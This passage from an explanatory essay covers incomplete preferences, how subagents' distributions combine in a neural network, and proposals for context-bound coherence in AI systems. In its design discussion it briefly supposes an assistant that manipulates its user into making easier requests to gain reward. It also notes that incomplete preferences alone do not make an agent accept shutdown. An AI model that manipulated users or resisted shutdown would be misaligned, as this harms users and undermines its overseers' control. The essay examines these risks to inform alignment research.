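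If both go diving with $10 each, Mia is $10 better off than if she had gone diving while Leo went on safari. But Leo's two outcomes are unranked, so the pair's outcomes seem unranked too. The same holds for every other comparison between the lotteries. By negative dominance, the second lottery can't be better after all.

Thornley's and Petersen's rules don't answer this objection, because it involves only one choice. A defender of incomplete preferences could reject negative dominance. If we represent the incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions, every function in the family gives the second lottery higher expected utility, because of the extra money. That is a reason to choose it even though no single outcome is clearly better. But negative dominance is plausible, so having to reject it is a disadvantage.

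### When joining benefits every subagent

John and David compare each new pizza with the one they have. We can also ask whether subagents do better as parts of a whole than they would alone. Lee, Kondor and Ngo study this question in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), where they model agents as probability distributions over outcomes. An agent's distribution $P_i$ describes both what it predicts and what it tends to bring about, and the agent's utility from outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. They chose this utility because training rewards neural networks for giving a high log-probability to the data.

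The whole combines its members' distributions by multiplying them, with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] > \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

Suppose one subagent gives eating a probability of 0.80, sleeping 0.19 and playing 0.01, and another gives them 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19. Multiplying the two distributions with equal weights produces about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Eating becomes more probable because both subagents favour it, while one subagent's low probability reduces each of the other outcomes. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.540 to −0.509. Averaging the distributions instead would leave eating at 0.80 and lower each subagent's expected utility to −0.805.

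Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others, and that two agents with different distributions can't both benefit when there are only two outcomes, even if the whole multiplies their probabilities. The combined probability then lies between theirs. If they favour different outcomes, each would rather move further towards its own favourite, and if they favour the same one, the more confident agent loses. With three or more outcomes, all the members can benefit, as in the example, but some sets of agents are incompatible whatever their weights.

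An agent may gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, so a designer who builds a modular agent out of smaller modular agents has to check for such losses at each level.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, if training strengthens a language model's helpful persona while keeping its overall behaviour almost the same, the weight of an opposing persona must rise. They describe this as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have located such personas in any particular network. They also show that one distribution can be split into subagents in many different ways, which is a reason for caution.

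The model's measure of benefit is also narrow, because it treats what a part expects as good for that part. AvoidWolf may be confident that the wolf is coming without wanting it to, but the model would count the wolf's arrival as good for AvoidWolf. The results apply best to parts whose probabilities describe what they tend to do, and less well to parts that predict one thing and want another.

### Whether designers should aim for global coherence

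*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Thornley and Petersen to argue that rational agents need not be expected-utility maximisers. It adds that many utility functions are computationally intractable to maximise exactly, and that we learn little from knowing only that an agent has a utility function, because we can describe even an agent that does nothing as maximising one.

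They suggest that designers consider AI systems that are coherent only within a given context, much as Elga and Rayo require coherence within a fragment but not across fragments. People already use tools this way, with one goal when sorting photographs and another when writing code.

Giving a system a different reward function for each context doesn't by itself prevent it from having complete preferences across contexts. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for completing an easy request and half a point for a hard one. If it maximises its total points, it has a reason to persuade its user to make easier requests.

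Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant instead rank two histories against each other only if the same contexts occur at the same times in both. It could then prefer a good answer to a bad one for any given request, but would have no preference between receiving an easy request and a hard one. They don't claim this is the only way to make an AI system safe, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

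Developers often collect data that hides gaps in human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that they usually make people choose between two alternatives and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. A person with reasonable preferences can then look inconsistent, and a system that learns from the answers may acquire rankings that the person never had.

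A preferential gap also doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave its context alone. An assistant with no preference between easy and hard requests might still influence its user if it chooses arbitrarily among its available actions. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen accepted that incomplete preferences aren't enough to make an agent allow people to shut it down, and that Thornley's proposal for such an agent needs further requirements. A committee like John and David's would be less likely to interfere, because it keeps what it has unless everyone prefers a change. But the same rule can leave it with a mushroom pizza when both members would rather have pepperoni.
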